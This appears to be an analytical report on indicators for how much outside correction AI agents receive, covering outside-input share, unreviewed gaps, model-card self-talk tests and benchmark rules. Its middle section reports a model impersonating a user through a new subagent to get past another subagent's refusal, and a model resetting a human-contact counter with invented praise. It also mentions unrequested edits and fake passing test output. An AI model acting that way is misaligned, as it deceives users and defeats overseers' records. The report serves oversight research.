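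Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark already penalises a mild form of self-set work. It counts any change to a file outside the task's scope as a failure, even if the change is useful. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 solved more of the assigned problems at higher effort, but its overall score peaked at medium effort. Above that level, it occasionally added things nobody had requested, such as a comment in a neighbouring file.

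Checks and interventions also need careful definitions. A review by another instance doesn't count as a check, because it is model output. The agent's own tests are a borderline case, since they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Approvals can inflate the intervention rate. A user who approves 100 commands without reading them is counted as intervening 100 times, while a user who watches the run and corrects it twice is counted as intervening twice. Corrections are more informative when companies report them separately from approvals.

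Product names don't reliably show whether two partners are the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 count as the same model because they have identical weights. Safeguards also pass some of Fable 5.1's requests to other models. In one of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of them. The log therefore has to record which model answered each call.

A company could record what ended each run, since none of the seven indicators covers the stopping rule. An increase in runs that end at a time or token limit, instead of when the agent finishes, would be a move towards self-talk.

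### Text that only looks like outside input

When an agent writes a plan to a file and reads it back later, the plan arrives as a tool result but is still model output. If 300,000 of the coding agent's 900,000 tool-result tokens came from files it had written, its outside share would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 (600,000/1,200,000).

Running a file can give an agent outside input even when reading it would not. An agent can't decide whether its program will crash, so an error message from the computer is outside input. But if the agent writes a program that always prints "all tests passed", that line is model output. A practical rule is to count text as outside input if something other than a model could have changed it. If a user edits ten lines of the agent's plan, only those ten lines are outside input. A harness could apply this rule to files by recording who wrote each line, as version-control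 software does.

Under this rule, the outside share can fall for a harmless reason. As models write more of a company's code, its agents will read more model-written files, even if tests and users correct the agents as often as before. Test results, sensor readings and messages from people are better indicators of how much correction agents receive than files are, so companies should count them separately.

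A model can also present its own output as a message from a person. Anthropic's internal monitoring found a case in which a subagent refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent, told it "I am [user's name]", and said that the user had written the review, when the user had written only the word "post".

In another case, Fable 5.1 was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no person had answered. It reset the count after claiming praise from a user whose name it had made up. Each kind of incident occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. These incidents are still a good reason to let the harness do the counting, since a model can get its own record of human contact wrong.

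### Three designs compared

The table applies the six self-talk conditions to a coding agent that works until its tests pass, an assistant that stays idle until an event triggers it, and a loop like Headlong's in which the model chooses its next thought.

| Condition | Test-driven coding agent | Event-driven assistant | Self-guided thought loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside input | Not met: results arrive after most calls | Usually not met, but a timer or another agent may start a run | Mostly met unless someone writes to it or it runs a command |
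| No set task | Not met | Not met for requests; partly met if it looks for its own work | Mostly met |
| No checkable result | Not met | Partly met: the user can judge some results | Met for most thoughts |
| No stopping rule | Not met | Not met within a run, though the agent will wake again | Met: each run schedules the next |
| Same model as partner | Not met if it works alone | Usually not met | Not met, but it reads its own output in place of a partner's |
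| Earlier output carried forward | Met within the session | Met within a run, and across runs through memory | Met through one continuous record |

The assistant's position depends mainly on what triggers it. If the event inbox that Anthropic recommends also recorded who or what created each event, it would show how many runs were started by a person, an outside system or another agent.

High autonomy doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to self-talk. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million API tool calls from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent was acting. One of the highest-scoring groups, at 8.0, was automated checks on whether a system was running properly. No one requests each check individually, but each one reads the state of a real system and has a clear purpose.

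### Who could publish the figures

Developers of agent products are best placed to publish most of these indicators. Anthropic's study of Claude Code use up to April 2026 covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, using a method designed to protect their privacy. Anthropic can't see whole sessions of the agents that customers build on its API, so those customers would have to measure the indicators for those agents themselves.

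Outside firms can also measure some of this. *AI Agent Autonomy*, published on the Jellyfish Research blog, combines usage records from Claude Code with data from GitHub. It defines a turn as a series of interactions bounded by human input, which is close to the definition needed to measure the longest gap. That measurement would also require records showing which tool results contained outside input.

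The figures published so far are only near matches:

| Indicator | Who could publish it | Closest public figure | Supports the forecast | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside share | Developers and companies running agents | Token totals for agent teams, without the authors of the text | It falls in ordinary pipelines | It holds steady as runs get longer |
| Longest gap | Developers, companies and analytics firms | Turn lengths in minutes | It grows to hundreds of calls | It stays at a few calls |
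| Self-set tasks | Makers of persistent agents | FrontierCode scores, which penalise unrequested changes | It rises | People and outside events still start most work |
| Checked outputs | Companies running agents | The time it would take to read all agent output at Anthropic | It falls | Tests and reviews keep up with output |
| Interventions | Developers, for their own products | About 10 user messages per 100 actions in Claude Code | Corrections become rarer and nothing replaces them | Corrections hold steady, or good tests replace them |
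| Carried-over context | Makers of persistent agents | None known | It rises, mainly through model-written notes | It stays small or consists of original records |
| Same-model partners | Developers and companies running agent teams | A statement that models increasingly interact with other instances | It rises | People and other models remain the main partners |

The last of these public statements, in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), gives no percentage. Cassel et al. also tested how much consideration five models showed for other models, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more for models in their own family. An indicator that counts only identical models would miss this effect in a team of, say, a large and a small Claude model.

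In Anthropic's API data, 73% of tool calls had some form of human involvement. Depending on how involvement is defined, one instruction at the start could make every later call count, so the figure isn't enough to establish close supervision. It also doesn't measure how often anyone corrected the agent.

The indicators are most informative when read together. If the outside share fell, the longest gap grew, and companies checked less of the output, agents would be losing several sources of correction at once. If unattended running time doubled but the outside share stayed near 0.75 and the longest gap stayed at a few calls, the forecast would look much weaker. Companies should publish the extremes as well as the averages, because a few agents that run for days without correction would hardly affect a median.

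### Why task horizon is not enough

A longer task horizon is little evidence about the self-talk conditions, because METR's tasks come with a goal and a checkable result. Much longer runs can have both as well. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 engineering and research tasks, such as translating a large physics program into another programming language. According to Anthropic, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each one. Fable 5.1 failed outright in only 5% of attempts. Longer runs of this kind wouldn't support the forecast.

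Agents with short horizons can also drift. In 2025, when the longest horizons were a few hours at most, the two shop agents in Project Vend spent their nights talking about eternal transcendence. Their drift depended on a quiet channel and a harness that kept calling them rather than on the ability to finish a day's work.

Horizons will also probably keep growing whether or not the forecast is right. To take some invented probabilities, if someone gives the forecast even odds and thinks horizons have a 95% chance of rising over the next year either way, seeing them rise leaves the odds unchanged. A fall in the outside share of ordinary pipelines from 0.75 to 0.5 could be more informative. If that fall had a 30% chance of happening when the forecast is right and a 10% chance when it is wrong, seeing it would raise the odds to three to one. Horizons would be a useful test only if people who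 accept the forecast and people who reject it expected them to change differently.

### Whether developers still publish self-talk tests

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a self-talk test in detail. *Section 7*, an online summary of part of the card, places the result in a chapter called "Impressions". The June card for Claude Fable 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1 have no such chapter, and neither table of contents lists a self-talk test. The Fable 5.1 card's welfare assessment covers interviews, preferences and emotional tone, but doesn't include a self-talk test.

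Anthropic therefore seems to have stopped giving the test its own section. It may only have reorganised the cards, and it may still run the test internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the November card's welfare assessment. This is at most weak evidence that the test had not returned, because a routine result might not have surprised him.

The Fable 5.1 card retains one trace of the earlier findings, a score for "spiritual behavior", which includes unprompted prayer, mantras and spiritual proclamations about the cosmos. The score comes from an automated audit in which an investigator model tests the target in about 4,100 sessions and a judge model scores dozens of traits. Scores for spiritual behavior hardly differed between models. Any filter for spiritual language, including this one, would miss the endings that replaced bliss.

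The audit is also a poor substitute for self-talk because the investigator is pursuing a task and keeps introducing new material. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit has limited coverage of very long runs and of work involving several agents. The investigator plays the other agents itself, which may not reproduce how real teams of agents behave.

Some of these gaps may be closing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though the tests still have limits. The impossible tasks are particularly relevant because the manager agent that filled its notes with talk of a payment apocalypse had refunds it could not issue.

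Outside evaluation serves other purposes. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study the model's possible effect on AI research. METR states that its summary does not assess the model's alignment.

The Fable 5.1 card mentions an internal Anthropic environment where all previous Claude models interact. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 for its opinion, the model replied that the older ones mostly make up stories about their lives because the prompt invites them to reminisce. Long transcripts from this environment could show whether mixing models prevents repetition or only changes its form.

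Anyone with access to a model can run a basic self-talk test. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a personal blog post, describes instances that agreed to end an unproductive conversation but continued for dozens more exchanges. In another conversation, two instances of Claude Opus 4.6 kept sending each other "hi". Such posts can be an early sign of a new pattern, but they can't replace regular tests with fixed prompts and large samples.

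Consistent measurement matters because a change of method can look like a change in behaviour. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, from the same online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports consciousness as the main topic of about 35% of Claude Opus 4's conversations. Anthropic's 2025 figure of 90–100% described how the conversations began, not their main topic, so the difference is not evidence that the model changed.

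A test closer to deployment would give an agent an ordinary job, let it finish, and then keep calling it for another thousand steps. Developers could publish the outside share and the longest gap with the results to show how closely the test resembled the pipelines their customers run.
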